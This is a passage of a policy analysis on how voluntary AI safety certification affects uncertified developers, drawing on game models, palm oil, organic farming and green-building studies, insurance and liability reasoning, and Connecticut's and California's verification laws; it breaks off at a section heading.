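Suppose a developer's payoff is 8 if it and its rival both cooperate by keeping up their safety work, 2 if only it does, 9 if only its rival does, and 4 if neither does. The developer should then defect whatever it expects its rival to do. If a certificate adds 1.5 to the payoff of any developer that cooperates, cooperating becomes the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more likely than not to cooperate. If the certificate adds more than 2, cooperating is better whatever the rival does. A credible certificate can also make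 each developer more confident that its rival will cooperate, because it lets each check that the other is keeping up its safety work.

### The race to the top

Supporters of certification hope that it will turn a race to cut corners into a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be the most trustworthy. The argument needs four premises:

1. Certified developers gain sales, staff, capital or official favour.
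2. Their rivals see the gain.
3. The rivals can meet the standard without losing much speed.
4. The certificate tracks real safety.

Evidence from other markets supports the first premise for sales. Badges raised orders on the freelance marketplace and bookings on Airbnb. But those buyers were paying for their own benefit, not to protect strangers. Supporters can reply that employees, investors and governments care about strangers. Askell and colleagues note that staff at technology companies have shown concern about the social effects of what they build. An official pilot scheme in Connecticut would also give certified developers some help in court.

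The second premise was easy to satisfy in the laboratory, where participants saw their opponent's moves, earnings and progress after every round. An AI developer sees much less about its competitors. If a bank signs with a certified competitor, the developer may never learn whether the certificate mattered or the bank preferred the competitor's model. Buyers could solve much of this problem by publishing their requirements, so that developers know how much a certificate matters to buyers before losing a contract.

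The third premise depends partly on how long an audit delays development. In Gan's scenario, a delay of three months, about as long as a basic audit can take, would cut a lab's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33 to about 29 per cent, or to 24 per cent if arriving early mattered twice as much. A three-month audit need not cause a three-month delay, because auditors can interview staff and read documents while development continues. But the work needed to pass the audit also uses chips and staff that could have gone into the next model. The least careful developers have the most such work to do, so the premise is most likely to fail for the firms whose improvement would matter most.

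The fourth premise matters more in a race than elsewhere, because a certificate that developers can easily get without being safe rewards them for speed and also gives them a good reputation. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* warns that audits can create false confidence and that developers may learn to perform well on the audit itself. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under recent American proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers.

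Supporters can point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

### Paying the auditors

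A government could also try to make certificates more reliable by changing how auditors earn money. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying private regulators to inspect AI companies. Under "Bounty Incentives", the government pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. Under "Vigilant Incentives", the government always pays, but takes the money back if it discovers the regulator missed an unsafe company.

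Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods of detection. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to take precautions. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever of their peers are doing best. The main example uses these values:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of regulators and of AI companies | 50 each |
| Speed of a company that skips precautions | 1.5 times the safe speed |
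| Chance that an unsafe company causes a disaster | 60% |
| Value of winning, per period of a safe race | 100 |
| Cost of precautions to a company | 1 |
| Chance that a good regulator detects an unsafe company | 60% |
| Chance that a poor regulator does | 0% |
| Speed of an unsafe company once caught | Half the safe speed |
| Extra cost of being a good regulator | 1 |
| Government payment for each company | 1.2 |
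| Learning rate (how strongly players copy success) | 0.02 |

With these speeds and no regulation, society is better off with safe development once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 per cent, but companies choose it only when the risk exceeds about 78 per cent. (The paper prints the two conditions with their inequality signs reversed.) The 60 per cent risk in the example lies between these thresholds, where good regulation can help most.

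Bounties fail there because a regulator that invests in good detection has nobody to catch. Companies behave safely, so the regulator earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent. A regulator with poor detection also catches nobody, but it has spent nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to skipping precautions.

With vigilant payments, good regulators instead earn more than poor ones. A good regulator deters unsafe behaviour and keeps the payment, which leaves it with 0.2 after costs, while a poor one lets unsafe companies through, loses the payment and earns nothing. Many regulators then invest and many companies become safer, though some of both still return to their earlier behaviour. Much larger payments would keep more regulators careful, but they would also slow companies down when the risk was too low to justify it.

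The result bears more on how to pay certifiers than on spillovers, because every company in the model must have a regulator and none can stay uncertified. It also depends on a government that can find out what the regulators missed. In the journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the benefit was weaker when there were only about ten AI companies, and there are fewer than that at the frontier. The companies in the model behave safely because a regulator that catches them doing otherwise can slow them to half the safe speed. A voluntary certifier can't slow a developer down, even by withdrawing its certificate.

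## Movement of customers and risky activity to uncertified firms

Customers may leave a certified AI developer because the certificate's requirements lead it to refuse more requests, charge more or release its models later. The developer may also move risky projects outside the certificate's scope. In both cases, some of the harm that certified firms used to cause happens elsewhere.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

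Suppose certified firms account for 70 per cent of use, and certification cuts the harm they cause from 10 incidents per million uses to 6. Uncertified firms cause 20. Before certification, the market-wide rate is 13 incidents per million uses (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20). If no customers move, certification lowers the rate to 10.2 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20).

Each percentage point of use that moves to an uncertified firm adds 0.14 to the total, because those uses now cause harm at a rate of 20 instead of 6. A shift of 20 points cancels the gain of 2.8, and a larger one leaves the public worse off than without the scheme, even though every certified firm has become 40 per cent safer and no uncertified firm has changed.

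More generally, let h₀ be the certified firms' harm per use before certification, h₁ their harm afterwards, and hᵤ the harm per use at uncertified firms. Displacement cancels the direct benefit when the share of certified firms' customers who leave reaches

(h₀ − h₁) / (hᵤ − h₁)

which here is 4/14, or about 29 per cent. The formula doesn't contain coverage, so the same fraction applies whether certified firms start with 20 per cent of the market or 70. If uncertified firms are no more harmful than certified firms were before the scheme, the fraction is 1 or more, and displacement can't leave the public worse off than before.

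The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Total harm if no one moves | Points of use that must move to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 20 |
| Certified firms cut harm only to 8 | 11.6 | 12 |
| Certified firms cut harm to 2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Uncertified firms improve from 20 to 18 | 9.6 | 28 |
| Uncertified firms get worse, from 20 to 22 | 10.8 | 14 |
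| One use in 100 causes all the harm, and only those users move | 10.2 | 0.2 |

A stricter standard can afford to lose more customers, although it will probably also drive more of them away.

The last row matters most for AI, where a few malicious users could cause much of the harm. The scheme still fails once 29 per cent of harmful uses have left the certified firms, but those uses make up only 0.2 per cent of all use. Market shares would hardly change, so nobody could detect the problem from sales figures.

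Customers can also move to certified firms. If the certificate attracts 10 points of use to these firms, total harm in the main example falls to 8.8. The effect on total harm depends on the net movement, weighted by how much harm the people who move would cause.

### Palm oil in Borneo

Palm oil is one of the few products for which researchers have measured how certification affected activity outside its scope. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) sets a standard that bans growers from clearing primary forest and other areas of high conservation value. Auditors check each mill together with the plantations that supply it. In 2019, about 20 per cent of the world's palm oil was certified.

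Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, looked for spillovers in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They expected certification to affect uncertified land by two routes, and built a measure of exposure for each:

- **Corporate group:** the certified area of a company's Indonesian plantations divided by the total area of its plantations there. A company with 30,000 hectares, of which 12,000 are certified, scores 0.4.
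- **Local market:** the capacity of the certified mills within 82 kilometres of a piece of forest divided by the capacity of all mills within that distance. The researchers chose 82 kilometres after studying how far mills in RSPO audit reports were from the land that supplied them.

The researchers then used satellite records to track which of 48,157 forested grid points lost their trees each year from 2004 to 2016. Their statistical model estimated how the yearly chance of clearing changed as exposure rose. It controlled for lasting differences between plantations or villages and for anything that affected the whole region in a given year.

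The results depended on the legal status of the land. Growing oil palm is largely illegal in Indonesia's forest estate, which the government has set aside as forest. It is legal on land zoned for farming and other uses, although much of that land is also forested.

| | Inside the forest estate | Outside the forest estate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the yearly chance of clearing if the certified share of a company's plantations rises by 10 points | −0.14 points | No clear effect |
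| Effect on the yearly chance of clearing if the certified share of local mill capacity rises by 10 points | −0.05 points | +0.15 points |
| Forest saved by all spillovers up to 2016 (95% range) | 49 km² (7 to 141) | −46 km² (−72 to −18) |

Certified mills therefore seem to have shifted clearing from protected land to land where it was legal. Heilmayr and colleagues think the mills asked outside suppliers, probably smallholders, to prove that their fruit came from legal land, as the RSPO's 2013 standard encouraged. Other mechanisms, such as farmers learning better methods from certified neighbours, would not explain the opposite effects on the two kinds of land. But satellite images can't show who cleared a piece of forest or why, and the fall in clearing inside the forest estate was only marginally significant when the model included both measures of exposure.

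Together, the spillovers saved a median of 7 km² of forest across 1,000 simulations, with a 95 per cent range from a loss of 51 km² to a gain of 97 km². The direct effect on certified plantations was more certain, at 28 km² saved, with a range of 19 to 37 km². The extra clearing on farming land was larger than this direct benefit. Certification probably still saved some forest overall, but only because it also protected forest on uncertified land inside the forest estate.

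The median saving for all effects combined was 52 km² of forest, and 81 per cent of the simulations showed a net saving. The separate medians of 28 and 7 km² add up to only 35 km², so the total is best treated as rough. Kalimantan's oil palm plantations lost 14,432 km² of forest after the first certificate in 2009. The median saving is about 0.4 per cent of that loss, and the highest estimate is under 2 per cent.

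Companies did not appear to shift clearing from their certified plantations to their uncertified ones. Heilmayr and colleagues offer two reasons. First, members of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) can usually borrow, so they are less likely to need the money and machinery freed by leaving one forest standing in order to clear another. Second, rules against clearing protected areas apply to all of a member's land, including uncertified plantations.

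The study could miss some displacement. A member company might sell its forested land to a company outside the RSPO and buy land that was already bare, which would improve its record without saving any trees. Restrictions in Borneo could also raise the price of palm oil slightly and encourage clearing in Papua, Africa or South America, which the study did not cover.

### Certifying plantations with little forest left

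The direct benefit was small for a different reason: certified plantations had little forest left to protect. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018) had already identified this in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*. By 2015 certified plantations held just 330 km² of forest, less than 1 per cent of all the forest left on Indonesian oil palm plantations. A comparison with matched uncertified plantations found that certification cut the yearly rate of forest loss by a third, from 9.8 to 6.6 per cent of the remaining forest, but a one-third cut on 1 per cent of the forest reduces the total loss by only about 0.3 per cent.

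Even a standard that stopped all clearing on certified plantations would have saved only about 112 km² of forest, less than 1 per cent of what Kalimantan's plantations alone lost in roughly the same years. Certified plantations lost 91 km² after they began the certification process, and Carlson and colleagues estimate that they would have lost about 21 km² more without certification.

Growers had several reasons to certify land with few trees. A plantation needs a working mill before it can apply, and a mill needs enough planted land to supply it. Companies usually certified their oldest plantations first. Indonesian law also requires companies to use all the arable land they lease, including forested land, so a company that wanted to operate both legally and sustainably did better to avoid leasing forest.

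Some growers may have cleared forest early because they expected to seek certification and the rules did not yet apply to them. About 97 per cent of the clearing on certified plantations between 2000 and 2015 happened before the plantation's mill announced that it would seek a certificate. Carlson and colleagues compared plantations that had been similar in 2003, before the RSPO existed. Four to eight years before certification, those that later got certificates cleared 36 per cent more forest than expected. Afterwards they cleared 20 per cent less, but that fall was not statistically significant. The early clearing may instead just be how companies develop a plantation.

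Measuring a certification scheme's coverage by sales can greatly overstate how much of the risk from AI it covers. A developer could certify a mature customer-service chatbot long before its newest research model, because the chatbot would need few changes to pass. Certified products might then account for most of the industry's sales but very little of its risk. A developer could also finish its riskiest training runs before applying for certification.

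### Organic farms and their neighbours

The effect of certification on other producers can also reverse as more producers become certified. *Spillover effects of organic agriculture on pesticide use on nearby fields* (Larsen, Noack and Powers, 2024) uses records of about 14,000 fields a year from 2013 to 2019 to study certified organic farming in Kern County, California. Organic rules ban many synthetic pesticides, so an organic field may have more insect pests, but also more of the birds, spiders and beetles that eat them. Both the pests and their predators can spread to nearby fields.

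When the area of organic cropland within 2.5 kilometres grew by 10 per cent, pesticide use fell by about 3 per cent on organic fields and rose by about 0.3 per cent on conventional ones. The rise was small, but conventional fields made up about 95 per cent of the county's cropland. Pesticide use on conventional fields rose only after nearby fields had become organic, which makes it more likely that the organic fields caused the rise.

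Larsen and colleagues then simulated how total insecticide use would change as organic farming spread. When a few organic fields were scattered across the landscape, total use rose because the extra spraying on conventional fields outweighed the savings on organic ones. At higher coverage, it fell. If organic fields were evenly scattered, Kern County's 5.5 per cent coverage would be too low to reduce total use, but California's 20 per cent target would be high enough. Grouping organic fields together prevented the initial rise. At 20 per cent coverage, insecticide use would fall by about 10 per cent with grouped fields and by about half as much with scattered ones.

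The initial rise may depend partly on the statistical model, which works in percentage changes. An increase from 1 to 2 hectares of nearby organic land counts about as much as an increase from 100 to 200, so the first few organic fields have a large estimated effect on their neighbours. Larsen and colleagues found the same rise and fall in data on counties across the United States, but those data did not separate organic from conventional fields. The researchers also had no counts of pests or their predators, so they inferred the biological explanation from how much farmers sprayed.

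The only part of the pest example that applies to markets is the possibility that a scheme does harm at low coverage and good at high coverage. In a market, the cause would have to be the choices open to customers, not the spread of pests. Suppose customers who leave a certified firm choose another supplier at random, in proportion to market share. At 20 per cent coverage, four in five of them end up at an uncertified firm, so with the harm rates in the main example the benefit disappears if 36 per cent of customers leave their supplier. At 70 per cent coverage, only three in ten end up at an uncertified firm, and 95 per cent of customers would have to leave for the benefit to disappear.

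Palm oil may be an example of high coverage. By 2020, refiners with 83 per cent of the refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia had pledged not to buy from growers that clear forest. Stigler and colleagues found that a mill had only a 47 per cent chance of still selling to the same refiner a year later. They suggest, but could not confirm, that a grower whose current buyer had made no pledge may still have avoided clearing forest because its next buyer might refuse the fruit.

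High certification coverage does much less to stop a customer who wants something that no certified firm will sell, because that customer will keep looking and needs to find only one willing uncertified supplier.

### How close a substitute open-weight models are

Many AI users could switch from a certified developer to an uncertified one that publishes its models' weights. How many would switch depends on how well an open-weight model can do the same work.

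In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The gap widens between releases, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. Earlier models show no steady trend. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The method leaves out any better closed models that developers may have but have not released.

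Open-weight models are further behind closed models at cyberattacks, one of the uses that a safety certificate would be most likely to restrict. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) used different tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

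Users will not care about the gap between open and closed models if an open model is already good enough for their task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open and closed models could both do tasks that take a person less than about eight hours. Closed models had a clear advantage only on tasks of roughly eight to twelve hours, and neither kind could reliably do longer ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it also reported areas where closed models were well ahead. In one test of finding several facts in a very long text, a leading closed model scored 89 per cent and a leading open one 41 per cent.

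Many customers already use open models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. No safety certificate yet exists that could have driven these users away from closed models, and the price probably attracted many of them. But because open models are already widely used, many users would find it easy to move. Half of the developers in a survey for Mozilla used both open and closed models.

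Businesses face more obstacles to using open models. In the same survey, 27 per cent of developers named the cost of computing or infrastructure as a problem with open models, and 26 per cent named security, privacy or legal compliance. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Closed services usually come with the security and privacy paperwork that a bank or hospital needs, so these customers are unlikely to leave a certified model just because it refuses a few more requests. A small software company that rents an open model from a hosting service faces fewer obstacles.

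Attackers have even less reason to stay with a certified developer, since they don't need compliance documents and can remove an open model's safeguards. The people most likely to leave because of a certified developer's restrictions could therefore be the ones who would do the most harm elsewhere. The last row of the table of break-even points covers this case, in which a tiny movement of users cancels the whole benefit.

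The gap still delays the move to open models. Suppose that in the main example 25 points of use would move as soon as an open model could do the same work. Total harm would then be 13.7, compared with 13 without a scheme. If the open model arrives three months after the certified one, harm averages about 12.8 over the first year, slightly less than without a scheme. With a six-month gap, the average is just under 12. After the first year the scheme does net harm, unless users have returned to newer certified models.

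Delaying cyberattacks may be valuable in itself, because defenders can use the time to find and fix weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI warned that the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models leaves defenders less time to prepare. On current figures, a certificate that kept dangerous cyber abilities away from most users of closed models would delay attackers by about half a year.

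### Projects and staff

Displacement inside a company may be more likely in AI than it was in palm oil. Palm oil growers could borrow enough to develop all the land they wanted, so protecting one forest did not free money they needed to clear another. AI developers are short of chips and experienced researchers, so if a certificate stops one project, its chips will go to another, possibly an internal model outside the certificate's scope. In an extreme case, Gan's simulated labs responded to a safety rule by putting all their remaining computing power into research.

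One possible remedy, based on the membership rules of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), is to require a developer to accept some basic limits on all its activities before it can certify any of them. These limits would need to cover subsidiaries, internal models and joint projects. A developer could still avoid them, as a palm oil grower might, by selling a risky business to an uncertified company or licensing the technology to one. The certified developer's record would then improve while the work continued at a company with fewer obligations.

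Staff who move to an uncertified firm can also bring risky work with them, or they can bring safer habits. Heilmayr and colleagues describe both possibilities for contractors who clear land for palm-oil companies, but could not measure either separately. When certified companies clear less forest, contractors have less work and may offer lower prices to other customers. But contractors who learn the legal limits while working for a certified company may also respect them on other jobs.

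If a certification standard forces an AI developer to stop a project, a researcher who worked on it might continue it at an uncertified start-up. This is more likely if the standard bans a whole line of research, because researchers in that area must then change either their subject or their employer. A safety engineer who leaves a certified developer, on the other hand, might bring its safety tests to the new employer.

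## How buyers, auditors, insurers and the law extend a standard to uncertified firms

A developer without a certificate will notice if a government department rejects its bid or an insurer doubles its premium, but it may never learn that consumers thought less of it for lacking one. Insurers and courts can also make a developer pay for harm to strangers, which its customers have little reason to care about.

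### Green buildings in California

The best evidence that one buyer's rule can change a wider market comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required green certification for their own buildings but not for private ones. Most of these rules specified LEED, a certificate that the non-profit US Green Building Council awards based on points for a building's environmental features. The council also accredits architects, contractors and other professionals who pass an exam on the standard.

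Cities with such a rule were larger, richer and greener than those without one, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. From 735 cities, the researchers matched 26 that had a rule with 180 that did not. The matched cities had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses among their cars, a rough sign of environmental enthusiasm. A second comparison covered cities that had no rule but bordered a city that did.

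| | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Cities compared | 26, with 180 matched cities | 80, with 291 matched cities |
| Extra private buildings registered for LEED, per year of the rule | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Average number registered per city, 2001–2008 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| Extra accredited professionals, per year of the rule | 9.2 | 0.7 |

Each year that a rule was in force therefore added more than a quarter as many registrations as an average city in the comparison had in eight years. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a summary of an earlier draft, reported that LEED spread nearly twice as fast among private developers in cities with a rule.

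The rise in accredited professionals in cities with a rule was significant only at the 10 per cent level. When Simcoe and Toffel compared each city with its own past, the effects were significant for neighbouring cities but not for the cities with a rule. Neighbouring cities were already gaining accredited professionals faster than their matches before the rules began, possibly because cities debate a rule in public before they adopt it.

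Simcoe and Toffel think the rules helped break a deadlock. Architects and builders had little reason to learn the standard until clients asked for it, and clients had little reason to ask until enough local professionals knew it. The rules guaranteed work on public buildings for professionals who knew the standard. Two other explanations fit the data less well. They did not find a larger effect in greener cities, which would be expected if the rules had worked through publicity, or in small cities with little competition, which would be expected if the rules had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper.

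A deadlock is possible only if more professionals lead to more green buildings and vice versa. Because the two rise together, it is hard to tell cause from effect, so Simcoe and Toffel used instrumental variables, which are outside influences that change one without directly affecting the other. They isolated the effect of professionals using rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, since architects trained to work under those rules also take jobs nearby. Multiplying the number of accredited professionals within 25 miles by about 2.7 led to 0.56 more private registrations in a city. They estimated the opposite effect using the amount of new construction in a city, adjusted for its population, and found that each registration led to about three more accredited professionals.

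A deadlock requires both effects, but their presence doesn't prove that there was one. The first estimate is also valid only if rules in distant places affect a property developer solely through the supply of professionals. That condition may not hold, because a company that builds across a region might learn about LEED in one city and use it in another.

The researchers warn against applying their results to very different markets. Governments are unusually large customers in construction, accounting for 26 per cent of American spending on maintenance and repair. Green buildings also bring their owners lower energy bills and higher rents. LEED was just becoming the leading standard at the time. The study did not measure whether the extra certificates reduced energy use.

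### Requirements passed from customer to supplier

A company can also require its suppliers to meet a standard, and they may require the same of their own suppliers. This is a common account of how the ISO 9000 family of quality standards, which includes ISO 9001, spread around the world. In this account, European companies adopted it first and required it of foreign suppliers, and other firms in those suppliers' countries then followed. Charles Corbett tested the account in 2006 with a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries and found results consistent with it. Ford and General Motors likewise told their suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard.

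These cases show that large customers can get their suppliers certified. The cases are weaker evidence that this improves the suppliers' practices, because a supplier that only wants to keep a contract has reason to do the minimum the certifier will accept.

In AI, a bank could require a certificate from the software company that runs its customer service, and that company could require one from the developer of the model it uses. This works only where each firm has a contract with the next. If the software company rents an open-weight Chinese model from an American hosting service, the bank's requirement can extend to the host but not to the model's developer, which may not know that the bank uses its model.

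### Purchasing rules for AI

Suppose a developer keeps half of each dollar of sales after running costs, and a basic audit costs $450,000 a year, the middle of Brundage and colleagues' estimated range. The audit pays for itself if $900,000 of yearly sales depend on it. That is 18 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $5 million, but only about 0.02 per cent for one that earns $5 billion. One government contract could persuade a large developer to get certified, while a small one would need a sizeable share of its customers to ask for certification. Both would also bear the costs of improving their practices and delaying releases.

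A buyer's rule also affects uncertified firms differently depending on how it is worded. If the buyer accepts only certified suppliers, a small developer that can't afford the audit loses the sale and has no reason to improve. If the buyer also accepts equivalent evidence, such as test results and a description of the developer's security, the developer has a reason to adopt the standard's requirements even without certification. The buyer then has less certainty about the developer's practices, because it has to judge the evidence on its own.

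Simcoe and Toffel also warn that a rule with a sharp threshold may draw suppliers to just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better. A government that bought from any certified developer might likewise weaken the incentive to exceed the standard.

Two of the conditions that favoured LEED may not hold for AI. No safety standard for frontier developers is close to becoming dominant, so a public buyer would have to choose one early and might choose badly. Private buyers may also gain too little to demand certification, because some precautions, such as securing a model's weights, mainly protect outsiders. A government has more reason to require those precautions, because it is also responsible for the safety of people who never use the model.

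### Trained auditors and the queue for them

Auditors' work for large developers could make certification cheaper for others, much as architects learned from public buildings and applied their skills to private ones. An auditor who has tested one developer's defences against misuse can test another's faster, and can often reuse software written for the first audit. The first client's contract may forbid the auditor from sharing some of this knowledge. California's new law, SB 813, will require auditors recognised under it to send the state a yearly summary of their standards and methods, although they may redact trade secrets and security details.

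In the short run, large clients may leave small developers without an auditor. Simcoe and Toffel explain that public purchasing can crowd out private buyers when supply cannot grow, although they found no clear example in green purchasing. The risk looks greater for AI because six large companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors.

Suppose qualified teams can complete 20 audits a year and six large developers want three each, which leaves two for smaller firms. If the work attracts new auditors and capacity grows by half each year, 12 audits remain for smaller firms in the second year and 27 in the third. Without the large developers' demand, capacity might have stayed at 20, all of it open to smaller firms. In that case, the demand leaves smaller firms worse off for two years and better off afterwards. If capacity grows by only a fifth each year, they are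 worse off until the fifth year.

The number of AI auditors may well grow slowly. In 2004 a building professional could take the LEED green-building exam for about $350 after a short course and perhaps 20 hours of extra study. By contrast, an AI auditor may need to understand model training, computer security and corporate governance, and AI developers often hire people with the same skills.

If auditing grows too fast, inexperienced auditors may issue certificates that mean little. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors under the White House accord. The question is fair, though Desai's company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements. California partly addresses the problem with a second law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters reports that the law bars registered auditors from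 negotiating for a job with a client during an audit.

### Insurance conditions

An insurer that covers a developer's legal liability may have to pay when the developer harms other people, so it has a financial reason to care about that harm. It could require a certificate, charge uncertified developers more, or write parts of the standard into every developer's policy.

Suppose half of all developers are careful and cause an average of $2 million each in insured claims a year, while the other half cause an average of $6 million each. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $4 million, ignoring its own costs. If certificates identify the careful ones, it charges certified developers $2 million and the rest $6 million. A careless developer that improves enough to get a certificate then saves $4 million a year in premiums, whereas before it would have saved nothing by improving.

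A careful developer that can't get a certificate pays a higher premium, nearly $6 million instead of $4 million, if few other careful developers are in the same position. It could avoid the increase if the insurer inspected it directly or accepted other evidence, which an insurer might do to win a profitable customer.

Premiums reflect only what the insurer might pay. If a policy covers at most $100 million and an accident could do $1 billion of damage, the other $900 million has no effect on the premium. Insurers also set premiums largely from past claims, and there are few or none for the worst accidents that frontier AI might cause.

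Small developers may not buy insurance, because they have little to lose. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, which prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. A company with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million in the accident, so the precaution saves it at most $200,000 a year.

LawAI proposes making liability insurance compulsory for AI developers, as an alternative to verifiers whom developers choose and pay. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, while a verifier that does so may only damage its reputation. Compulsory insurance would also reach developers that avoid voluntary certification. It would work much like a licence, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate. The policies would need high limits to make insurers care about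 the largest accidents.

### How a standard becomes evidence of reasonable care

A person who sues an AI developer for negligence usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. American courts generally allow an industry's safety standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves, without treating it as decisive. An injured person could use a certification standard against an uncertified developer in four steps:

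1. The standard requires a precaution against the kind of harm that occurred.
2. Certified rivals take the precaution, so it was known, workable and affordable.
3. The defendant did not take it.
4. The precaution would probably have prevented the injury.

The legal argument against an uncertified developer depends on its failure to take a precaution that certified developers take. A developer that took the same precaution without being certified can defend itself with its own records, and one that lacks a certificate for unrelated reasons has done nothing wrong. Legal pressure therefore falls more precisely on unsafe practices than consumer suspicion does.

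In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula that clarifies the second step. A precaution is part of reasonable care if its cost (B) is less than the amount by which it reduces the chance of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L). The precaution in the insurance example satisfies the formula because B is $2 million and P × L is $5 million.

Suppose the precaution cost $8 million before certification began, and a developer could reasonably go without it. If work for certified developers then produces trained auditors and reusable tests that cut the cost to $2 million, omitting the precaution becomes negligent even though the risk has not changed. Certification can thus raise the legal duty of every developer in the market, including those that never applied.

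This effect should grow as certification covers more developers, because it is much harder for a rival to dismiss a precaution as unusual or experimental when most developers take it. Courts can also find a firm negligent for omitting a precaution that is not yet common. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs carried radios at the time. By the same reasoning, a certified developer can be negligent for failing to take an obvious precaution that its standard omits.

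The threat of lawsuits could also discourage developers from applying for certification. A failed application creates a document listing the developer's weaknesses, which an injured person's lawyers may be able to obtain. Developers may also lobby for a lenient standard if they expect courts to apply it to them.

The pressure is weakest on developers that are hard to sue. A court may struggle to make a foreign company hand over records or pay damages, and an open-weight developer can argue that whoever removed its model's safeguards caused the harm.

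### Connecticut and California

Two states have passed laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs), and neither law gives certified developers immunity from lawsuits. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up that state's pilot, which replaced a similar section of its broader AI law, according to Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

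| | Connecticut's pilot | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 | In force from 1 January 2027; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Number of IVOs | Up to five | No limit |
| What the state examines | The IVO's whole programme, including the level of risk it would accept | The IVO's expertise, methods and independence |
| Is assessment voluntary for developers? | Yes | Yes |
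| Effect in court | Verification is admissible in some private lawsuits | An audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive |

In Connecticut, a developer can use its verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for a risk that the verification covered. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the independent verification organization (IVO) or ignored a correction the IVO required.

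The Connecticut pilot has no rule about unverified developers, so an injured person would have to rely on the ordinary law of evidence to argue that such a developer should have met an IVO's standard. Each of the five IVOs may also propose its own definition of acceptable risk, so a defendant could cite the least demanding standard and the injured person the strictest.

California's SB 813 does not make anyone liable "solely for failure to comply with a standard". The word "solely" appears to leave room for a court to consider the failure alongside other evidence, though no court has yet interpreted it. Another California law already requires large frontier developers, whether or not they seek an audit, to publish how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and accepted industry best practices.

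Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers of certified models much more legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave them civil immunity for harm caused by those models. A later version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), instead had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

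These changes reduced the pressure on uncertified developers. If a typical developer expects to pay $4 million a year in damages, full immunity would give each certified rival a $4 million annual advantage. A presumption that defeated half of all claims would be worth $2 million. An audit that is merely relevant may be worth much less, so fewer developers will seek one for legal reasons. But immunity would have left injured people without compensation and removed the legal incentive to do more than the standard required. The final version accepts lower participation to avoid these problems, which seems sensible while nobody knows how well the standards will work.

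Other states have done less. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs a state commission to study whether an IVO framework is feasible. In March 2026, an Ohio House committee heard testimony on a voluntary scheme, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026). Fathom, the non-profit behind many of these bills, originally wanted states to offer legal protection in return for certification, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*.

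As introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The largest developers could then no longer opt out, and the remaining spillovers would be on smaller and foreign firms. The bill had not become law by early December.

### Whether private schemes delay public rules

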